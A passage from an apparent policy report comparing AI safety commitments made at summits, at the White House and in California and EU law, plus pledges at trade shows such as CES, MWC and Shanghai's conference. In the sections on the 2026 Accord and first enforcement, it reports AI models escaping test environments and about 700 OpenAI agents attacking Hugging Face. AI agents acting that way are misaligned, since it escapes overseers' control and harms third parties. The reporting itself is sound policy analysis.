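India got much more specific promises from investors. Vaishnaw said that he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. These are the main pledges, from The Asia Group and Fortune:

| Investor | Sum | Period | Something to check |
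|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | 120 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2026 |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | Growth from about 2 to 5 gigawatts of data centres |
| Microsoft | $50 billion, across the whole Global South | By 2030 | AI training for 20 million Indian workers by 2028 |
| Google | $15 billion, announced before the summit | Not stated | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam |
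| Yotta Data Services, with NVIDIA | $2–3 billion | Not stated | About 21,000 advanced chips in one data centre |
| Blackstone and partners | $600 million | A single purchase | A controlling stake in the cloud company Neysa |

The headline figure does not fit these periods well. Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion, enough to account for the whole total, but over seven and about ten years respectively. If they spent evenly, about $51 billion would arrive in the first two years. Adding all of Google's $15 billion and the $17.5 billion that Microsoft had committed to India in 2025 brings the sum to about $84 billion, still well under half the headline figure. The minister may have been counting other investors, or money promised within two years rather than spent. It is also unclear how much of the money is new, since Google repeated an existing plan and Microsoft said it was on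 pace to reach its figure.

Even so, the individual pledges are far more specific than the AI companies' commitments. A utility, a customer or a journalist can find out whether a data centre of a stated size has been built. Reliance's pledge of 120 megawatts is the first of the large ones to fall due, at the end of 2026. The sums are harder to verify than the buildings because a conglomerate can count solar farms and power lines as spending on AI. The AI companies' usage promise is easier to check in a narrow sense, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but that is because it requires so little.

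Breaking an investment pledge could also have more serious consequences. Reliance needs permits, land and goodwill from the government it made the promise to, and its shareholders will ask about a cancelled project. But they might welcome the cancellation if demand for AI turned out to be lower than expected, so the pledges are as much forecasts as promises. The summit's most exact commitments were these investment pledges, none of which concerns how anyone should build or use AI.

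### Geneva and the "Manchester Compact"

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit and that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028 (Swissinfo 2026). The Geneva meeting is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the word "safe" has returned to the programme, which lists the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI as one of two priorities.

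Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, is leading preparations for the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence over the agenda or political results. Gianotti's team will hold open preparatory events, where campaigners and researchers can ask for a review of the earlier commitments while there is still time to schedule one.

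Britain meanwhile plans to take the most serious risks to a different forum. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

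- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on incidents and independent checks go well beyond anything in the New Delhi texts, but they are aims rather than commitments. They don't define an incident or specify who would appoint the experts. Britain did set itself one early deadline. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

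Using the G20 comes close to the proposal, made after Paris, for a separate forum on the most advanced systems. The G20 is permanent, includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and meets every year whatever the host thinks of AI. But it normally works by consensus, so a determined member can weaken or block a text that a summit host would have published without that member's name. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both Washington and Beijing on board. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to nothing, but joining the Manchester Compact would mean letting outsiders check their own companies.

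## The same promises made to the White House and written into law

Companies have also made safety promises outside summits. The White House collected one set in 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and another in September 2026. In between, lawmakers in California and the EU made safety frameworks a legal duty. Many of the same companies made much the same promises each time, which raises the question of how much the summits themselves contributed.

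### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
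2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-made sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they are suited for;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

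The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The text gave no dates and appointed no one to check whether the companies kept them.

Its scope also widened. The July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company could have launched a series of improved models without the promises applying, as long as none surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

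The introduction to the Seoul commitments repeats all eight White House promises in almost the same words. The numbered part is new and adds risk thresholds, a promise to stop and a deadline for publishing a framework. Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories had already signed at the White House. By December 2025, eight of those ten had published a framework, compared with four of the other ten. Nationality explains much of the gap. Nine of the ten that signed both are American, and the two American companies that signed only at Seoul, xAI and Magic, also published frameworks.

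### How well the companies did

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

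The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged about 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, as one would expect if companies mostly promise what they already do.

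Companies scored well on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Labelling AI-made sound and images had the highest average score of any commitment. Companies without sound or image models passed automatically, which raised the average, but labelling would have ranked first without them.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Some of the companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so the promise made little sense for them. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the American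 AI safety institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no document, so a company may have done the work without publishing anything. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A point can also mean less than it seems to. Meta got one for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

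The study also has no measurements from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the White House changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they changed as a result. Without such reports, the fairest rating for most of the 2023 commitments is "impossible to tell". The public reporting commitment is an exception, because the promise was to publish. Companies did publish capabilities, but they published limitations far less reliably, and even OpenAI failed to report limitations to the researchers' satisfaction.

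### The Accord of September 2026

The second set of promises came after a summer of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

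The two-page text describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor should do the same. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed. None of the layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop.

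The Accord creates no legal duty. It states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

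| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in basic internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is keeping the Accord |

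These are among the most precise dates that any government has got from AI companies, and they are weeks away rather than at a future summit. None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so it is too early to rate any company. The government had also done some organising, and its AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

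Companies could still easily keep the auditing promise in form only. A company could keep it by signing a contract on 30 December, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and none of the dated steps involves publishing the findings. The companies also say only that they "will aim to have" the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Existing auditors and outside testers may well satisfy the requirement with little change.

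Washington also has a separate arrangement for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in a letter to Trump that September that the voluntary framework behind the arrangement was secret, although it gives the federal government priority access to models. The public can therefore read the companies' promises about checking their own models but not the terms of the government's reviews.

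### California's SB 53

California made the safety framework compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A capable model trained with less computing would fall outside the definition.

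Such a company must publish a framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading claims about how it follows its framework. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

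The law is a narrower version of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had objected that SB 1047 created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to include a way to shut models down, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks what they say about them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the resulting bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Among other changes, the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits.

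Researchers and advocates disagree about whether the law provides for verification. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that it empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critics have the stronger case, because the state receives reports and summaries but has no inspectors inside the companies and no right to test a model. Even Singer and colleagues, one of whom helped to lead the 2025 California report, want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

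The law has no auditors, but its fines could complement the audits under the White House Accord, which has no fines. A prosecutor who suspects a violation could demand an auditor's report that the company would never have published.

Making a company follow its own policy may also encourage it to promise less. Since the law passed, Anthropic has kept two documents, a compliance framework for California and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy in February 2026. It gave other reasons for the change, but any company now has a legal reason to avoid putting an unconditional promise to stop in the document that the attorney general enforces.

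Other states have copied the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act generally takes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report for the summits, chaired one of the drafting groups.

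Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Those that follow the code have a recognised way to show that they comply, and the rest must find their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in sales is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. The delay to the AI Act agreed that summer applies to its rules for high-risk systems, not to these rules.

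The code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk. Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, but it should still have given one to the AI Office if its largest models come under the safety chapter.

### Following one clause from Seoul into law

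The risk threshold is the best clause to trace because the rest of a safety framework depends on it. The wording of the two later texts comes from METR's comparison, and the last column shows what each text says about stopping.

| Text | What the company must define | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The point at which severe risks would be "intolerable", with an explanation of how it chose that point | It reduces the risk, or does not develop or deploy the model |
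| EU code, July 2025 | Measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached | It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" | Whatever its own framework says |

In all three, the company picks the threshold, but the EU code is the strictest about how it is defined. A limit described as a model that "could significantly help a beginner make a biological weapon" would probably satisfy the Seoul commitments and could satisfy California's law. Under the code, the company would need something it can measure, such as how many more steps of a laboratory task beginners complete with the model than without it. The requirement for a tier that the model has not yet reached is clever, because it stops a company from setting all its limits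 below the capabilities of models it already sells, which would leave it nothing further to watch for.

SB 53 is weaker than the Seoul commitments on requiring companies to stop, but it defines harm more exactly. The Seoul commitments left "severe" undefined, while the California law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. The law also drops the Seoul idea that companies should set thresholds with input from their home governments.

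Each law therefore kept about half of the Seoul clause. The EU kept the duty not to go ahead, and California kept the duty to publish, the only part of Seoul with a deadline.

### The first enforcement

SB 53 did not cover the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test, although it looked like an obvious first case for the law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is that the law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a breach of five customer datasets does not qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill that Newsom vetoed, thinks the veto was a mistake.

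California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway, under older laws. He served a subpoena on the company in September and filed a civil complaint on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public.

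Bonta wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, plus $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court might count a violation for every customer OpenAI misled, which could make the total much larger. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach and says it has since tightened its controls. No court has ruled on the allegations.

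The case matters for voluntary promises because part of the charge is deception. If a court agrees that a company's public statements about its safety practices can mislead customers, a pledge could become evidence against the company whether it was made at a summit, at the White House or on the company's website.

By December 2026, the European Commission had been able to fine general-purpose AI developers for only four months, which left little time for a first case.

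### Did the summits prepare the laws?

The Seoul summit arguably made later rules easier to adopt. Sixteen companies promised there in May 2024 to publish frameworks with thresholds, and within 16 months the EU and California had both written that idea into their rules. A company can less easily call a duty unreasonable after accepting it in front of ministers. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also had frameworks by the time the California legislature debated SB 53, very likely because of the Paris deadline, so complying with the law took them less work than it would have a year earlier.

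The dates fit the other reading better. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, before Seoul. In February 2024, Wiener introduced SB 1047, which already required developers to write a safety protocol. EU negotiators had settled the AI Act's rules on systemic risk in December 2023, and governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed at Seoul. The summit can't have inspired duties that lawmakers had already drafted. At most it influenced the detail that later went into the EU code and SB 53.

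The laws, the summit text and the company policies probably all drew on the same small group of people. METR advised companies on their frameworks, and Bengio worked on both the summits' report and the EU code. California and the EU would most likely have adopted much the same rules, with thresholds that companies set for themselves, even without the Seoul summit.

The Seoul summit's contribution is easier to see outside the United States and Europe. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates both published frameworks after signing there. Neither had signed anything at the White House. The leaders of American AI companies will come to Washington when a president invites them, but a Korean search company has no particular reason to. It is hard to see what other than Seoul would have led Naver and G42 to publish frameworks in 2024 and early 2025.

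## CES and other commercial expos

CES 2026, held in Las Vegas in January, had more than 4,100 exhibitors, while 20 companies eventually signed the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit. Commercial expos have the largest attendance, but attendance alone does not set norms.

People go to trade shows to do business. Moeran (2011), in *Trade Fairs, Markets and Fields*, observed book fairs in Frankfurt, London and Tokyo, where exhibitors negotiate with long-term partners, look over competitors' stands, pick up market information and maintain relationships. Sales can also be large. At the 2007 art fair in Maastricht, Moeran reports, 219 dealers arranged €790 million of sales, and dealers claimed to make 40–70% of their year's sales in its eleven days.

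Trade shows could produce norms in several ways. A manufacturer that sees three rivals offering a feature will probably add it by the next year. A buyer for a chain of toy shops can ask at every stand whether a talking doll keeps recordings of children, and refuse to order from anyone without a good answer. Companies also announce alliances around a shared technical format at shows, because the customers and reporters they want to convince are already there. These routes don't require a signed declaration, but they do require someone to want the practice enough to ask for it.

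In *Trade shows and the creation of market and industry* (2011), the sociologists Patrik Aspers and Asaf Darr studied a travelling show for real-time computing in the US electronics sector in the mid-1990s, when the market was only just forming. Real-time computing products move, store and process digital signals as they arrive. Sellers were unsure who would buy the new technology or exactly what for, and this uncertainty prompted the show. Aspers and Darr found that the show helped to establish who the market's members were and how they ranked, gave them a distinct way of doing business, and built networks among them. These became the social basis of what people later called the real-time computing industry.

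This is good evidence that a show can help create a market, though we can't know from one case whether the industry would have formed without it. Identities, habits and contacts took shape in this case, but a rule about how products should behave is a different kind of result. The history of CES is a better test of whether a show can help produce such rules.

### Blu-ray and HD DVD, January 2008

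In the mid-2000s, two disc formats competed to replace the DVD for high-definition films. Sony led the companies behind Blu-ray, and Toshiba led those behind HD DVD. A standard player for one format could not play the other's discs, so film studios had great influence, because a player is of little use without films. Warner Bros. was releasing films in both formats.

On Friday 4 January 2008, just before CES opened, Warner Bros. (2008) announced that it would switch to Blu-ray alone later that year, and gave consumer preference as the reason. The HD DVD camp had planned a press conference at the Wynn Hotel for that Sunday evening, and called it off the same day. The notice, which Engadget's *HD DVD group cancels CES press conference in wake of Warner announcement* (2008) reproduced, blamed the timing of Warner's decision. Toshiba complained that HD DVD players and PCs had outsold Blu-ray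 in the United States in 2007, and implied that Warner was breaking a contract. At Sony's own event Howard Stringer, its chief executive, joked that everyone at the company was "feeling a bit blue today", according to ABC News' *Is HD-DVD Dead?*

The show alone did not end the contest. HD DVD still had the support of Paramount and Universal, and BetaNews' *HD DVD cancels CES press conference after Warner's snub* (2008) called a quick end to the format war unlikely. It ended within seven weeks, after Netflix, Best Buy and Walmart backed Blu-ray in February and Toshiba said on 19 February that it would stop making HD DVD players.

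Warner made its decision to drop HD DVD in its own offices, much as officials settle summit declarations before the leaders arrive. CES provided the date and the audience. That mattered because a shop that stocks the losing format is left with discs it can't sell, so each retailer tries to guess what the others will do. When a press conference was cancelled in front of the whole trade, every retailer learned the same thing at once and knew that the others had learned it too. Warner's switch would probably have ended HD DVD anyway, but CES very likely made it happen sooner.

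Retailers face little such pressure over AI safety. A retailer that picked the wrong disc format lost money within months, but one that sells an AI product usually loses nothing if the maker published no safety tests.

### What companies promised in early 2026

AI companies had a large audience at three commercial events in early 2026: CES, Mobile World Congress (MWC) in Barcelona from 2 to 5 March, and GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference for its developers and customers. A small survey looked for announcements at CES and MWC that bound anyone to a safety, testing or disclosure practice. It used the organisers' releases, one web search for CES and two for MWC. It did not cover GTC or the press releases of individual CES exhibitors, so it could easily have missed promises made there.

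The survey found no such announcement at either show. These came closest:

| Show | Announcement | What the companies undertook | Why it does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | AMD's education pledge | $150 million to bring AI into more classrooms and communities | It concerns spending, not how anyone builds or tests AI |
| MWC | 6G commitment by Nvidia, telecoms operators and equipment makers | To build 6G networks on open, secure platforms with AI built in | It concerns the design of future networks, not the testing of AI models |
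| MWC | Mobile AI Innovation Initiative | To "explore approaches" to trusted data exchange and support responsible AI | No stated duty and no date for compliance |

The AMD pledge appears in *CES 2026* (2026), the closing release from the organiser, the Consumer Technology Association. The rest of the release covers products, including new AMD chips, Lenovo's AI platform and an assistant for users of Caterpillar machinery. The conference programme also included a half-hour session on building "resilient, ethical AI models", CES's *Promoting Promise, Preventing Peril*, but this was a talk, not a forum for making pledges.

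The organiser of CES does hire independent auditors to confirm attendance under the rules of an international exhibition association, and it publishes the results each spring. Exhibitors who pay for floor space want to know that the attendance figures are accurate, but they have no similar reason to want an audit of each other's AI.

The 6G commitment was the most substantial one made in Barcelona. TelecomTV's *MWC26* (2026) lists BT, Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, SoftBank and T-Mobile US among the operators, and Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia among the suppliers. Operators don't expect commercial 6G until about 2030, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept the commitment. But because the group includes both buyers and sellers of network equipment, it has a fair chance of getting its preferences adopted.

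The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, runs MWC and launched the Mobile AI Innovation Initiative there with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The announcement (GSMA, 2026) uses the words "secure", "trustworthy" and "responsible", but it is so loosely worded that nothing would count as breaking it, so its follow-through is rated "impossible to tell". In the opening keynote, the GSMA's director general, Vivek Badrinath, announced an Open Telco AI initiative and an AI model that reasons in Swahili, according to Microwave Journal's *MWC Barcelona 2026 Highlights* (2026).

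A lack of officials does not explain the result. GSMA's *MWC26 Barcelona closes 20th anniversary edition* (2026) reports that 54 ministers and 118 heads of regulatory authorities attended the show, nearly as many ministers as had attended the New Delhi summit two weeks earlier. A more likely explanation is that nobody at a trade show has both the wish and the standing to ask for a safety pledge. A summit host can require a pledge in return for a photograph with a prime minister, but an expo organiser sells floor space to the companies that would have to make the pledge.

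Vendors use commercial events to spread technical rules, such as protocols for connecting AI agents or provenance features in cameras and phones. They gain when others adopt these rules, but rarely gain when others adopt their promise to delay a launch for testing.

Shows also spread vocabulary, as the real-time computing show did for its market. The CES release divides the field into digital twins (simulated copies of real equipment), agentic AI, vertical AI (for single industries), industrial AI and physical AI (robots). The association's president had given Congress the same list four months earlier. The categories describe what a buyer can purchase, and none concerns how dangerous a system is.

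### The Consumer Technology Association

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which owns CES, also writes technical standards and lobbies on AI law. All three roles appear in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio* (2025), which the association's president gave to a House of Representatives subcommittee that September. Fabrizio described CES, mentioned more than 100 published standards, including some on AI transparency and accountability, and asked Congress for a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws.

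The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the CTA as a standards developer, which means the association has to follow an approved procedure for reaching consensus. A list by the Consumer Technology Association from July 2024 includes these AI documents:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CTA-2089-A | Definitions and characteristics of AI |
| ANSI/CTA-2096 | Guidelines for developing trustworthy AI systems |
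| CTA-5203 | Security threats to machine learning systems, and controls |
| ANSI/CTA-2089.1 | Definitions for AI in health care |
| ANSI/CTA-2090 | Trustworthiness of AI in health care |
| ANSI/CTA-2107-A | Managing and protecting health data |
| ANSI/CTA-2116 | Finding and managing bias in health care AI |

The most relevant Consumer Technology Association (CTA) standard is ANSI/CTA-2096, *Guidelines for Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (November 2021). It sets out principles and a method for reporting to stakeholders how a particular AI system follows them. The CES announcements lacked this kind of disclosure. The CTA could ask every exhibitor of an AI product to publish such a report, but nothing in its closing release suggests that it does. It began revising the standard in May 2026.

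There is little evidence that anyone uses these documents. More than 60 health and technology organisations helped write the health care trustworthiness standard (Miliard, *CTA intros new trustworthiness standard for healthcare AI*), so they at least thought it worth their time. ANSI's online shop lists the health care definitions among the CTA's best sellers (ANSI, *CTA*). Buyers may not follow them, although people probably use definitions without announcing it.

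The CTA's lobbying has been much more visible. In June 2025 its chief executive, Shapiro (2025), urged senators to keep a moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. A week later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) cited that margin when it opposed a second attempt that autumn. Fabrizio's request for a ten-year moratorium came after the Senate vote and 12 days before California's SB 53 became law. If Congress had agreed to the request, California could not have enforced SB 53.

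The association has a reasonable argument. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many with conflicting definitions, and a start-up can't afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules. Four-fifths of the CTA's members are start-ups or small and mid-sized companies. The association also says it wants a national framework with clear expectations on documentation and testing. But small firms' costs are a poor reason to suspend SB 53, because its main duties fall only on large developers. A moratorium would also have taken effect before any national framework existed, leaving voluntary standards, including the CTA's own, to fill much of the gap.

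CES itself became part of the campaign. In their opening keynote in January 2026, Gary Shapiro and Fabrizio criticised governments that impede AI, according to TWICE's *CES 2026* (2026). Four senators and the head of the Federal Communications Commission spoke at the show's policy summit, and Fabrizio interviewed Michael Kratsios of the White House on stage. A week later the Consumer Technology Association (2026) cited the attendance and the Kratsios interview in a statement to another House subcommittee, and asked Congress to "prevent harmful fragmentation". Shapiro then joined a coalition whose January letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sought only temporary preemption, in which federal law would override certain state laws.

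That subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, later drafted a bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The CTA welcomed it, although three years was less than a third of what Fabrizio had asked for. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, while Congress was still considering a federal minimum. The clearest effort to influence AI rules at CES 2026 therefore sought fewer of them, and it has not yet succeeded.

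### The GSMA's responsible AI roadmap

The GSMA has gone further than the CTA in getting companies to commit publicly. In September 2024 it launched its Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap, which 19 mobile operators committed to using, including Vodafone, Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Singtel and MTN. The launch was in London, six months away from the Barcelona show. The GSMA called this the first time a whole sector had committed to a common approach to AI, though the 19 operators were among hundreds worldwide.

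The roadmap is a self-assessment method developed with operators and the consultancy McKinsey. GSMA (2024) divides responsible AI into 20 items under five headings: vision, operating model, technical controls, third parties, and training and communication. An operator first decides how ambitious its use of AI will be over the next year, which sets its target. It then chooses an internal or external evaluator, interviews the people responsible, and gathers evidence such as incident response plans. Each item gets one of four levels: Foundational, Evolving, Performing or Advanced. The average of these is the operator's overall level. The operator should repeat the exercise regularly, for example every year.

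The lowest level requires only published principles, defined roles, basic criteria for choosing suppliers and a register of AI uses, which can be a spreadsheet, so a small operator can start easily. Averaging the levels is a weakness because it can hide gaps. Suppose the levels count as 1 to 4, and an operator is Advanced on 16 items but Foundational on all four technical controls, where the roadmap describes practice as ad hoc and manual. Its average is 3.4, between Performing and Advanced, although it may have no proper plan for when an AI system fails.

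The GSMA also publishes a step-by-step guide and a set of best-practice examples that draw on its earlier AI Ethics Playbook. By June 2026, the GSMA's *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI* named 24 adopters. The newcomers were América Móvil, China Unicom, KT, Telecom Argentina and VEON. Executives' statements on the page vary in how firmly they commit to the roadmap. Telstra is adopting it as part of its governance tools, KT "intends to gradually implement" it, and KPN's statement does not mention it. BT calls the roadmap an independent way to verify its approach, but the verification is independent only if BT hires an outsider to do the assessment.

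There is some evidence that operators use the roadmap. In November 2025 eight operator groups, seven of them among the original 19, met in Oslo to compare how they govern AI. The GSMA reports that the roadmap anchored their discussion, which covered supplier contracts, faster approval for low-risk uses and the new problem of AI agents. But according to GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI*, no two operators apply AI governance in the same way, and each has modified its own maturity framework. Deutsche Telekom's Claudia Nemat had praised the roadmap because it "creates comparability", but if every operator adapts the scale, an average of 3 may mean different things at different companies.

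A variety of methods is reasonable for companies that work under different laws, and sharing what works may do more good than a uniform score. But the variety makes the commitment hard to check. The roadmap suggests that an operator could show its results to its board and "potentially the public", but does not require it, and a search for published scores found none. The fairest rating for the 19 operators' promise is "impossible to tell". Each operator could change that by publishing its 20 levels once a year and naming whoever assigned them.

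## Shanghai's World AI Conference: a trade fair that issues declarations

The Chinese government runs the World AI Conference in Shanghai, whereas CES is run by a trade association that lobbies government. Five national ministries and commissions organised the 2026 conference with the city, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They included the ministries for foreign affairs and for industry, which fits an event that is part diplomatic meeting and part exhibition.

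The conference has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018, and in 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its title. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 companies attended the latest edition, held from 17 to 20 July. At the closing ceremony, investors signed agreements for 32 AI projects in the city worth 40.9 billion yuan, about $6 billion. The organisers also counted 20.36 billion yuan of intended purchases, which are not contracts, a quarter more than in 2025. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the governance meeting.

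India also combined a summit with a trade fair, but that summit series moves to a new host each time. The Shanghai conference has the same host every July, so Chinese officials can propose something one year and bring it back the next.

### The texts, 2024 to 2026

| Year | Text | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | The conference, with no list of countries |
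| 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The conference, with no list of countries |
| 2026 | Chair's Statement | China, as host |
| 2026 | Agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 governments at the ceremony, 38 by November |

The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 has five headings: development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. It uses "we" throughout without naming the governments included. No government could break it, because it gives no dates.

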